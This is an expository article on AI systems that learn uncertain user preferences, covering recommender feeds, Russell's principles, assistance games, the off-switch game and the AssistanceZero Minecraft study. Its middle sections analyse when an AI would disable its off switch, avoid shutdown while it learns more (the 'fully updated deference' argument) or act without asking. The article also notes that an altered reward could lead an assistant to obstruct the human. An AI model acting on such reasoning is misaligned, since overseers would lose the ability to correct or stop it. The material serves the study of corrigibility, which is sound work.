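# AI Systems That Learn Uncertain User Preferences Without Overriding Them

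## What it means for a system not to know what its user wants

Recommender systems and digital assistants act for people whose wants they can only infer. A recommender system picks what to show a person next, such as a video or a news story. A digital assistant carries out requests and can hold a conversation. Engineers usually build both around a fixed target, such as the number of clicks. Over the past decade, some researchers have instead worked on systems that treat the user's preferences, meaning how the user ranks the options, as unknown. Such a system learns these preferences from behaviour and conversation, and it neither acts against them nor changes them to make its task easier.

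Suppose a friend of Ruth's is waiting for test results for a serious kidney disease, and for two weeks Ruth watches videos about the disease to the end. Her video feed receives only clicks and viewing times. *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) describes a similar case and notes that people finish a video because they enjoy it, because it frightens them, or because they are checking whether it is true. The feed records the same viewing time in each case, although a frightened viewer may need fewer such videos and a sceptical one may need a single reliable source. An assistant with the same data could also ask Ruth why she finished the videos.

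Real services have begun to combine users' instructions with signals from their behavior. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Facebook started to let users add or remove interests through a chatbot prompt. Trattner notes that Facebook's owner, Meta, combines these instructions with its existing signals, which leaves users unsure how long an instruction will hold once their clicks contradict it.

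### Choices, statements and reflective judgments

Evidence about preferences comes in three main kinds: choices, statements and reflective judgments. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, imagine a party guest who has eaten nearly all the potato chips in front of her. Her eating is a choice, and economists call a ranking inferred from choices a "revealed preference". The host may conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl, while she is hoping that someone will move it out of reach. If she tells the host so, that is a statement. If she thinks it over the next morning and decides that a handful would have been about right, that is a reflective judgment, and it may match neither what she ate nor what she told the host.

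Kleinberg and colleagues turn the story into a model of an online platform. After each video, the viewer still wants another with probability *q*; otherwise she is done, and further videos only waste her time. Separately, each video has a probability *p* of triggering an impulse that carries her to the next one before she has considered leaving. Suppose one viewer has no such impulses and a *q* of 3/4. She watches four videos on average and wants all four. Another viewer has a *q* of 1/2 and a *p* of 2/3. She also watches four on average but wants only two. (Those two must be good enough to make opening the app worthwhile.) The platform can't tell these viewers apart by session length, so it can serve its users badly even if its owners care only about their welfare.

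Field evidence supports the same conclusion. Many feeds rank content by predicted engagement, which is measured use of a service, such as clicks or viewing time. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users in February 2023: the first ten that the site's engagement-based ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, users did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking had selected. One likely reason, given in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026), is that behavioural signals over-represent fast, emotional reactions.

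Asking users what they want has its own problems. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) notes that people may not report their preferences honestly and that the wording of a question can sway the answer. Stated preferences are also incomplete. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of news recommendation, compared the interests that 698 users had declared with what they clicked on. The declared interests included the most-clicked category for 77% of users, against 55% to 62% in randomised comparisons, but they missed much of the range of what people read. A timeline that Milli and colleagues built from users' own answers contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more content that agreed with what the user already believed.

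The gap between what people click on and what they say they want is hard to measure. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied 20 young Americans who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. The researchers deliberately excluded four people who showed no such gap, so the study offers evidence about how people explain the mismatch but not about how common it is.

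Reflective judgments look like the best evidence of what users want, but they are the hardest to obtain. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, tested a browser extension that prompts YouTube Shorts viewers to think about what they want while they scroll, then adjusts the feed to match. In a ten-day study with 15 people, 49% of the videos in the Compass feeds were ones the users wanted to see, compared with 20% for a group who had to start every change themselves. But much of the gain came from the automatic adjustments, and a prompt that helps people form a view may also steer it. A deeper problem is that reflection may not reveal what people really want. Many scholars define a person's true interests as the preferences she would have with full information, no pressure and time to think. Franklin and colleagues reply that these conditions already express a meta-preference (a preference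 about one's own preferences), and that some people find their real wants in the emotional parts of their lives.

### Basic and derived preferences

Preferences can be basic or derived. A basic preference is for something a person values for itself, not for what they believe it leads to. Someone who prefers the taste of black coffee to that of tea, and can give no further reason, has a basic preference. A derived preference rests on a basic preference plus beliefs. *A Task-Centric Perspective on Recommendation Systems* (2025) uses the example of a traveller who must pick one of ten hotels in a city she has never visited. If she books the one by the station because she values sleep and believes the hotel is quiet, her preference for it is derived. If she then learns that trains run all night, she will want another hotel, even though she values sleep as much as before.

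*Preference Change*, by Strohmaier and Messerli, uses "fundamental" for the preferences called "basic" here. The distinction between basic and derived preferences matters for any system that learns from choices, because a booking made before the stay reflects the traveller's beliefs as well as her values. Ruth's interest in kidney videos is also derived. It comes from caring about her friend and believing that the friend may be ill. When the test results turn out to be reassuring, she stops believing this and loses interest in the videos, but she still cares about her friend. A feed that has listed her as "interested in kidney disease" has recorded only the temporary interest.

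### Priors, posteriors and best guesses

Machine learning researchers generally represent what a person wants with a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes. One reward function for Ruth might give every medical video a high score, while another might do so only until her friend's results arrive. A system that does not know which is right can keep both and assign each a probability. Its probabilities before seeing the evidence are its prior, and its probabilities afterward are its posterior. To calculate the posterior, the system multiplies each prior probability by the chance of seeing the evidence if that reward function were correct, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%.

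Suppose the system starts with a 60% probability that Ruth's interest is lasting and a 40% probability that it is temporary. She finishes a video. Later the system asks whether she wants more, and she answers, "only until the results come".

| What Ruth may want | Prior | Chance of finishing the video | After the click | Chance of this answer | After the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical videos in general | 60% | 90% | 60% | 10% | 16% |
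| Medical videos until the results | 40% | 90% | 40% | 80% | 84% |

The click doesn't change the probabilities, because it is equally likely whichever of the two things the user wants. Twenty more clicks of the same kind wouldn't change them either. The answer changes them from 60% and 40% to 16% and 84%. Multiplying each starting probability by the chance of that answer gives 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, and dividing each product by their sum gives the new probabilities.

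The middle columns depend on an assumption about how a person with a given want would behave. Franklin and colleagues cite a 2018 formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann that observation alone cannot establish both what an agent prefers and how rational it is without assumptions about what counts as rational. For example, someone who finishes a video may be a sensible viewer who wanted it or an impulsive viewer who did not.

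How a system uses its probabilities matters as much as how it gets them. Suppose that, before Ruth answered, another month of kidney videos was worth 5 points to her if her interest would last and −10 if it would not. A system that optimises a single best guess treats the 60% candidate as certain, calculates a value of 5 points and shows the videos. A system that keeps the whole posterior calculates 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 10 = −1 and leaves them out, for a score of zero. A system that can also ask shows the videos only if Ruth says she wants more, which she would do 90% of the time if her interest were lasting and 20% of the time if it were temporary. This is worth 0.54 × 5 − 0.08 × 10 = 1.9 points on average, so asking is still the best option if the question annoys her enough to take away half a point.

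A common way of training language models is closer to the best-guess design. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes how people choose between pairs of answers, developers fit a reward model to the choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that score well. The people choosing usually cannot say that two answers are incomparable. Someone who has to pick anyway may pick differently on another day, and the data will then make her look irrational when she had no ranking to report.

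### Russell's three principles

The best-known statement of the alternative comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In the 2019 book *Human Compatible*, and again in the chapter *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell criticises what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people fix an objective and the machine pursues it. Outside the laboratory, he argues, people can seldom write down their objectives completely and correctly. He proposes three principles instead:

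1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

The principles developed over several years. A 2016 version in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* and the conference slides of Russell (2017) use the word "values" for what the book calls human "preferences". The third principle draws on inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that infers reward functions from behaviour. Behaviour here includes a person's deliberate efforts to teach the machine what she wants, as well as her clicks.

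The second principle, that the system is uncertain about the objective, is the unusual one. Russell argues that this uncertainty matters wherever more evidence may still arrive. Where nothing can resolve it, he accepts that a system can average over the candidate objectives and pursue the average. In Ruth's case, pursuing the average meant leaving the videos out, and asking led to a better result. Researchers have made the idea precise in assistance games, which are formal games where human and machine share one reward function that only the human knows at the start. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if the human in such a game is less than fully rational, the machine stays under her supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about what she wants.

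The third principle is riskier, because clicks are a poor guide to what people say they want. Russell concedes in his 2016 article that people are inconsistent and weak-willed, so their actions do not always reflect their values. Franklin and colleagues question the first principle instead. They argue that trying to make machines serve human preferences is futile if it ignores that machines can change those preferences.

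### Three ways of overriding a preference

A system overrides a person's preferences when it acts against them, or when it replaces or freezes them without her say.

A person or system can act against someone's preference without bad intent. The host does this by refilling the bowl, and a feed does it by showing Ruth kidney videos in the week her friend gets good news.

Changing a preference is harder to notice. Russell argues in his chapter that an algorithm that maximises long-term clicks will learn to make people's clicks more predictable. Ruth might become a habitual viewer of alarming medical videos, and the feed's predictions about her would then be accurate. Russell's argument is about what the objective rewards. He is more cautious about actual harm, writing only that the effect may be contributing to polarisation.

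Freezing, or "lock-in", means holding a person to preferences that she would otherwise have revised. Trattner's feed, which keeps returning to an illness after the worry has passed, is only a mild example, because the user has already moved on and the feed is using outdated information about her. The freezing would be complete if the steady supply of videos kept her from moving on, or if an assistant withheld everything that might give her new interests.

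The main difficulty is that preventing one of these failures can cause another. A system could avoid changing Ruth's preferences by screening out anything that might shift them, but it would then also screen out an article that corrects a mistake of hers or an unfamiliar book she would have come to love. A system that is free to change her preferences can score well by making her easier to please. Her satisfaction afterwards is poor evidence that the system served her well, because she is judging by the preferences it changed. Russell's list of open problems includes how to make decisions for someone whose preferences change over time and how to ensure that a machine has nothing to gain from changing them.

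## The off-switch game: why uncertainty gives a machine a reason to defer

Assistance games turn Russell's three principles into mathematics. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, 2016) introduced these games under the name in its title. The same researchers then used the off-switch game to study when a machine that could act on its own would do better to defer, meaning leave the decision to a person. They showed that a machine unsure of what someone wants can have a reason to defer to her. The result rests on several assumptions, and later researchers have tested each of them.

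### The assistance game

An assistance game has two players, a human and a machine. At every step, both see the state of the world, *s*, and each chooses an action. A reward function *R*(*s*, *a*, *b*; θ) gives both players the same score for the human's action *a* and the machine's action *b*. The human knows θ (theta), which represents what she wants. The machine has only a prior over the possible values of θ, which it updates to a posterior as it watches her act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this posterior is all the machine needs to remember about the past.

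Sharing a person's reward is different from copying her wants. A machine that sees someone make coffee every morning should learn to bring her coffee, not to want coffee itself. The shared reward also gives the human a reason to teach the machine. In the paper's example, she makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The machine then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ.

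Suppose θ is 0.49, so that she likes staples slightly more. If she thinks only of her own output, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The machine infers that she prefers staples and makes 90, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own output is worth 1.00, but the machine infers that she likes both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 points on her own output and gains 4.1 on the machine's. Her best policy is to make one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people do whatever is best in the moment, but here she accepts a slightly worse immediate result to teach the machine what she prefers.

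The definition keeps θ fixed for the whole game, so the human's preferences never change.

### Act, switch off or wait

A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to disable its off switch, even if nobody has given it an instinct for self-preservation. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied this problem with a very small assistance game. The machine is considering one action, whose value to the human is *U*. She knows *U*, and the machine does not. The machine has three options:

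- It can act at once, bypassing the human. She gets *U*.
- It can switch itself off. She gets 0.
- It can tell her what it plans to do and wait. If she allows the action she gets *U*, and if she switches the machine off she gets 0.

A faultless human allows the action exactly when *U* is zero or more. Waiting therefore gives her *U* when *U* is positive and 0 when it is negative, which is to say max(*U*, 0). Whatever *U* turns out to be, max(*U*, 0) is at least as large as *U* and at least as large as 0. The same must then be true of the averages. Writing E for an average over the machine's posterior:

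E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of acting or switching off, whichever is higher. Waiting is strictly better as long as the machine assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

Suppose Ruth's assistant could book her a non-refundable weekend away. The trip is worth +10 points to her with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Booking it at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 points on average. Asking first is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, because Ruth turns the trip down if it would be bad for her.

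The result holds only if the human's decision depends on *U*. If lightning were as likely to switch the machine off before a good action as before a bad one, waiting would give a mixture of *U* and 0, and the machine could do at least as well by either acting or stopping, whichever had the higher expected value.

### Mistaken answers

People make mistakes, so suppose Ruth gives the wrong answer with probability *p*, whether by refusing a trip she would have enjoyed or by accepting one she will regret. Asking is now worth 0.7 × (1 − *p*) × 10 − 0.3 × *p* × 10, or 7 − 10*p*. This is more than the 4 points from booking at once only if *p* is below 0.3.

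The margin shrinks as the assistant learns more about Ruth:

| Probability that the trip is good for Ruth | Value of booking at once | Value of asking | Asking is better while *p* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4 | 7 − 10*p* | 30% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 − 10*p* | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10*p* | 1% |

When a good trip and a bad one matter equally, the assistant should defer only while Ruth is less likely to be wrong than its own best guess. It therefore has less reason to defer as it learns. If Ruth errs one time in ten, the assistant should ask her when it is 70% sure but not when it is 95% sure, even though she is just as reliable as before. The burden of asking also matters more as the assistant becomes surer. At 95%, even a faultless answer adds only half a point, so a question that annoys Ruth by half a point is not worth asking.

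Unequal stakes can lower the threshold much further. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) considers a hotel booking whose value could be anything from −10 to 90, with every value equally likely, so the machine is 90% sure that the human wants the hotel. Booking it outright is worth 40 on average, and asking a faultless human is worth 40.5. Once she errs more than about 1.2% of the time, the machine does better to book without asking. The threshold is so low because booking a hotel she dislikes loses 5 points on average, while a mistaken refusal forgoes 45.

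Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed a more realistic human, who rarely errs when much is at stake. They represent the machine's beliefs about *U* as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the best alternative is then

Δ = σ² × *r* − |μ| × *c*

Here *r* measures how steeply the human's chance of allowing an action rises with its value to her, and *c* is the probability that she overturns the machine's best guess. The first term grows with the machine's uncertainty and with *r*. The second is the value that would be lost by waiting if her interventions were random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later covered arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and found that the machine's best choice depends on just five statistics.

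Designers can make a machine more deferential by making it less certain than its evidence warrants, but this also makes it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine served its user best when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Additional uncertainty reduced its usefulness more steeply when it had more actions to choose from.

Some loss of deference may also be desirable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a related result by Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell that when people are imperfectly rational, a machine can serve them better by inferring what they want than by following their orders literally. According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), researchers disagree about whether this kind of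 conditional deference is a benefit or a flaw.

Neth also distinguishes between learning from someone and deferring to her. The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that, under certain assumptions, free information never makes a decision worse on average. But a machine that defers has to do what the human says, even if it suspects a mistake. If the assistant is 95% sure Ruth wants the trip and she errs one time in ten, her refusal lowers the probability that the trip is good for her to 68%, and booking it is still worth 3.6 points on average. An assistant that could hear her answer and then decide for itself would book the trip anyway.

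Machines may not always value learning either. Good's theorem applies to an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Neth points out that a machine built to give extra weight to the worst case may avoid information, because information can mislead. Exact updating also takes too much computation in many realistic problems, so a machine might reasonably doubt that it will update correctly.

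### Errors in the machine's model

In the calculations so far, the machine's list of possible preferences includes the true one. Misspecification means that the list is wrong, for instance because a programmer made an error. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how such an error can remove the reason to defer. In its example, an AI system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the system calculate 2 + 52θ instead.

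The faulty system values the risky action at 2 or 54, both higher than 1, so nothing it learns about θ can change its choice. It loses 50 points in 5% of cases, when the sign is wrong and θ is 1. The average loss is 2.5 points, more than the system could ever gain by working properly. Giving it the option to shut down does not help, because it calculates that continuing is better for either value of θ.

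A system with a hard-coded rule to obey shutdown orders does better. The human can order the safe action and then shut the system down if it disobeys, which is worth 0.9 points on average. However, the rule works only if the system cannot avoid situations where the human can use it.

Defenders of assistance games accept that misspecification is a problem. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, shows that a machine whose model omits something the person cares about can keep making mistakes indefinitely. He proposes making the machine uncertain about more things. It can treat the reward function its designers wrote as evidence about the one they meant, and take into account that they wrote it with particular situations in mind.

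Milli and her co-authors proposed a different check, in which the machine follows orders for a while and tests whether its model predicts them. Carey replies that this leaves the machine exposed to any errors the check does not cover. To be safe in general, the machine would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and no computer can reason exactly over all possible worlds and values. The original theorem still holds, but it gives no protection when the designers have made a mistake, which is the case people want an off switch for.

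### Fully updated deference

*Problem of fully updated deference*, an article from Arbital, a reference website that covered AI alignment, examines the endpoint of the erosion of deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the article as a reply to Russell's group by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation.

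Suppose an AI gives equal probability to three possible utility functions (scoring rules for outcomes). It starts to pursue the first, then sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button. It concludes that the first must be wrong, which leaves the other two at 50% each. A compromise between them would score 5, whichever is correct. The programmers know which one is correct and would score 7 on their own, so shutting down looks better than compromising. But the AI could score 10 by avoiding shutdown, studying the programmers until it knows which function is correct, and then pursuing it. An AI that foresees this has a reason to avoid shutdown while it is still uncertain.

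Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noticed a version of this problem. In their game, the human's decision is the machine's only source of information about *U*. If the machine had other sources, it might disable its off switch, learn from them and then decide.

If designers tried to keep the machine from learning too much by making human behaviour uninformative, they would also remove its reason to wait for Ruth's answer. Her answer is human behaviour too, so a machine that believes her behaviour reveals nothing about her preferences expects to learn nothing from it. If the machine then pursues the average of possibilities it can never tell apart, it behaves as though it had a single fixed objective.

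Defenders reply that once a machine has correctly learned a person's preferences, it can stop asking her without harming her. When the assistant is 95% sure and Ruth errs one time in ten, booking the trip outright is worth 9 points to her on average, and asking first is worth 8.5. If she would rather make such decisions herself, the reward function should include that preference too. On this view, fully updated deference causes harm only when the machine's hypotheses don't include her true preferences.

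Arbital's answer is that they probably will. When the article appeared, in 2017 or later, nobody had found a formal starting point from which a machine would reliably learn what people value. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the danger with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It might ask people about the colour, but none of its hypotheses includes their not wanting the paperclips. The defenders' reply works only to the extent that they can solve the misspecification problem.

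Some recent theory therefore no longer relies on uncertainty to protect the off switch. Researchers call a machine corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet five standard requirements for corrigibility in every problem of a broad class. It proposes several objectives in a strict order, with safety ahead of the task. Benavoli and colleagues similarly give a shutdown instruction absolute priority, so no amount of success at the task can outweigh it. Designers would still have to specify the top priority correctly, but that is a much smaller job than describing everything a person wants.

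### What the human can see

The off-switch game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows only whether its code is of the older or the newer type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

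| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks without saying which type of code it has, the person should refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0. This policy is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 point on average. The assistant does better if it runs older code immediately and asks only about newer code, which is worth (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 points. So even with a perfectly rational person, always deferring is not the best policy.

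One remedy is for the assistant to tell her which type of code it has. She can then approve only the combinations that work, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2 points. Garber and colleagues prove that if the machine can pass on everything it has observed, the human can safely make every decision. More information or communication never lowers the score the two can achieve together, but giving the human more information, or adding a limited channel of communication, can make the machine's best policy less deferential. The theorems cover a single decision with free feedback, so they don't establish what happens over a long working relationship.

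*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models repeated decisions in which a machine either acts or asks, while a human either trusts it or oversees it. Overman and Bayati prove that if the machine benefits from acting more often on its own, the human cannot be worse off as a result. For this guarantee to hold, the designer has to set up the rewards so that a single shared function captures what either player gains by changing strategy, and so that asking is burdensome in a particular way.

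### Values without a common scale

All these games assume that *U* exists, meaning that a number can represent how good an action is for the human. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, rejects this assumption and criticises assistance games by name. Spizzirri draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. A utility function ranks every pair of outcomes. If Berlin is right, some pairs have no correct ranking, so no utility function can fully represent what people value.

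A machine could instead keep several objectives and leave some outcomes unranked. Spizzirri replies that the machine must still choose what to do, so it would have to weigh the values against each other, choose arbitrarily or ask a human every time. Constant asking would be impractical on a large scale. This objection weakens the case for autonomous action more than the case for deference, since a machine that cannot rank two options has a good reason to let the user choose. Berlin's position is influential but contested, and Spizzirri does not claim to have ruled out every workaround.

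Benavoli and colleagues model assistance as a signalling game, in which the human's choices convey her preferences. If she is forced to choose between options she cannot compare, she can look irrational, which weakens the machine's reason to defer to her. Suppose Ruth cannot compare the options in a tenth of the assistant's proposals and answers those at random. An assistant that assumes she always has a ranking will count half of those answers as mistakes, so she will seem to be wrong 5% of the time. An assistant that is 95% sure then has no reason to ask her.

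They solve this by dropping the assumption that people can rank every pair of options. They also find that, in the versions of the game they study, the human gains nothing by lying about her preferences. An earlier paper on the same approach, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), notes that its example assumes both players know the machine's prior, which is unlikely in practice.

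### Learning the goal in a single step

Assistance games are usually impractical to solve exactly, because the machine has to plan for every posterior it might reach. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies a class of games in which a single human action reveals the goal, so the machine no longer has to plan under uncertainty.

In one example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. The first possible shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the person wants the first shape, but the robot gives it a probability of only 20%. She puts her block at the side. An ordinary inverse reinforcement learner models someone who wants the first shape as always doing this, and someone who wants the second as doing it half the time. It therefore raises the probability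 of the first shape to only 33%, puts its own block on top and completes the wrong shape. Placing her block on top would not have helped either, because the first shape has no block there. If the robot's initial probability for the first shape is below one third, she has no way to get it.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this by having the robot reason about how a helpful teacher would act:

1. The robot imagines a person who works alone.
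2. It imagines a simple robot that interprets her actions on that basis.
3. It imagines a person who anticipates how the simple robot will respond. If she wants one block in each position, she puts hers on top, because that rules out the other shape.
4. It interprets the real person's action as though she were this second, more strategic person.

A block at the side now means that she wants both blocks at the side, whatever the robot believed before. This method is provably optimal when every goal has its own distinct signal and the human loses nothing by sending it. The two players then do as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start. The theorem covers the limiting case of perfectly rational players, and the paper tests the method only on the block example. It leaves games in which one action is the best signal for several goals to future work.

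Within this class, even a robot that is 99% sure of the wrong goal will change course after one action. But the human and the robot must interpret the signals the same way. Hadfield-Menell found in his dissertation that, in a related problem, such signaling codes can produce the best possible learning, but can do arbitrarily badly when the two sides use different codes. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that their robot gives people more control even if its model of them is inaccurate, because it responds more strongly to what they do. This helps a person who is trying to steer it, but one who wants one block in each position and puts hers at the side without thinking about the signal will get the wrong shape.

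## An assistant that helps build a house it has not been shown

The robot that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac studied had to choose between two shapes. Most earlier experiments with assistance games were also small, with about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The game is set in Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. Only the person can see the blueprint of the house, so the assistant has to work out what to build by watching her.

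The two players share a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 positions, each empty or holding one of nine kinds of block. At each step a player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. The assistant cannot ask questions. Both players gain a point for every change that brings the grid closer to the blueprint and lose a point for every change in the wrong direction, no matter who makes it.

Some help requires little knowledge of the goal. Once the person has outlined a foundation, the assistant can dig it out without knowing what the roof will look like. Decorations are harder to help with. If the assistant assigns probability *p* to a block being right, placing it is worth *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points on average, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

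### Why ordinary reinforcement learning did almost nothing

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and gradually shifts towards those that earn more reward. Laidlaw and colleagues first trained an assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The assistant easily learned to build houses when it could see the blueprint, but with the blueprint hidden, it contributed 0% of the house on average. The simulated human it was supposed to help took 203 building actions, compared with 200 when working alone.

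An untrained assistant places blocks more or less at random. If one in ten were right, each block would lose 0.8 points on average, while doing nothing would lose none, so the algorithm first learns to stop building. To get any further, it has to learn to predict the house and to act on its predictions at the same time, using a very noisy reward. The reward includes points the human earns or loses, a guess that is 70% likely to be right still loses a point three times in ten, and a session can last 1,500 steps.

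The researchers tried to reduce the noise by rewarding the assistant only for its own actions. Together with an extra training signal for placing correct blocks, this raised its contribution to 7%. But they warn that the change could be dangerous. A shared reward gives a point for a correct block whoever places it, but under the altered reward, a block that the human places earns the assistant nothing and uses up a point it could have earned, so the assistant could gain by getting in the human's way and then doing the work itself. Laidlaw and colleagues do not report seeing this happen, but they note that an assistant with this reward is no longer playing an assistance game.

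### Predicting first, then planning

AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. It extends AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero knows the rules, so it can calculate where each move leads. The building assistant knows neither what the human will do next nor which blocks will earn points, so its network has to predict both. From everything that has happened so far, the network produces four outputs:

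- **The goal:** a probability for each kind of block at each position.
- **The human's next action:** a probability for everything she might do.
- **The value of the situation:** an estimate of the points still to come.
- **The assistant's own move:** a first estimate of which moves are promising.

A tree search then uses these predictions to try out many imagined continuations:

1. The search picks the assistant's move with the highest score, *Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*). *Q* is the move's average result so far and *P* is the probability the network first gave it. *N* counts all the tries from this situation, *n* counts the tries of this move, and *c* sets how strongly the search favours moves it has seldom tried.
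2. It draws a human action from the network's predictions.
3. It works out the new grid and estimates the points by averaging over the possible goals, Σ *p*(θ) × *R*(*s*, *a*, *b*; θ).
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation it has not examined, and uses the network's value estimate for whatever would follow.
5. It adds the result to the averages of the moves that led there.

After many continuations, the assistant favours the moves that the search tried most often.

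During training, the assistant plays with a simulated human. The researchers then adjust the network so that its suggested moves come closer to the search's choices and its value estimates come closer to the points earned. They also train it to predict the human's actions and the true blueprint, which the assistant can't see while it plays but the training process can use afterwards. When the assistant misplaces a block, the network therefore learns what should have been there, while PPO learns only that it lost a point. Adding the same prediction training to PPO did not make it work well, which suggests that planning with the predictions matters too.

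With the same simulated human, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and reduced the human's actions from 200 to 158. It did equally well when the researchers switched off the search after training, so the network had learned to choose good moves directly. The method is not guaranteed to find the best strategy. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) describes designing learning algorithms with such a guarantee as an open problem, and proposes a method for games of communication, a narrower class.

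### The simulated human

The assistant trains with a model of a human builder, so its training depends on how that model behaves. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models, some of them trained on 18 recorded sessions with five people. Four of the eight show the main differences. Prediction error measures how badly a model predicts the actions of people building alone.

| Model of the human | Prediction error | House built after 10 minutes |
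|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% |
| Maximises reward (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitates people | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitates people and plans ahead | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The reward-maximising models build far faster than people but predict people's actions badly. Assistants that practised with them did worst when paired with other simulated humans. Assuming a faultless human simplifies the mathematics of the off-switch game, but a faultless simulated human is a poor training partner. Pure imitation predicts individual actions best, but its small errors accumulate and it falls behind. The researchers chose the model in the fourth row, which uses imitation to suggest human-like moves and search to pick useful ones.

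With this partner, AssistanceZero built 26% of the house and cut the human's actions from 245 to 179. The pair also finished 93% of the house instead of 90%. An assistant trained by imitation built only 3%, and the human still took 241 actions. That assistant first learned to predict builders' actions from 10,000 simulated sessions with the blueprint removed, then learned to copy a human expert who helped in nine real sessions.

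Laidlaw and colleagues designed this imitation training to resemble the early stages of training a language model, but nine sessions provide far fewer examples than a language model learns from. They did not test the later stage, in which people compare a model's answers. They argue that single moves in Minecraft, such as a step to the left, would be hard to judge.

### Real builders and their corrections

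Sixteen participants then each received a different house that the assistants had never seen, and built it five times. After a practice build, they built it once alone, once with the imitation-trained assistant, once with AssistanceZero and once with a human expert, who could not see the blueprint either. People get faster with repetition, so the researchers balanced the order of these four conditions across participants. They did not tell participants which assistant they were working with.

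Participants rated the helpfulness of AssistanceZero at 3.1 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. With 16 participants, the averages are imprecise (the 90% confidence interval for AssistanceZero is 2.7 to 3.5), but the 1.4-point gap between the two trained assistants is much larger than this uncertainty.

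Participants were particularly impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. In an example on the project's website, Laidlaw and colleagues show an assistant that has built the stone walls one block too high. The human breaks one of the extra blocks, and the assistant helps her remove the rest, although nobody programmed a rule for this.

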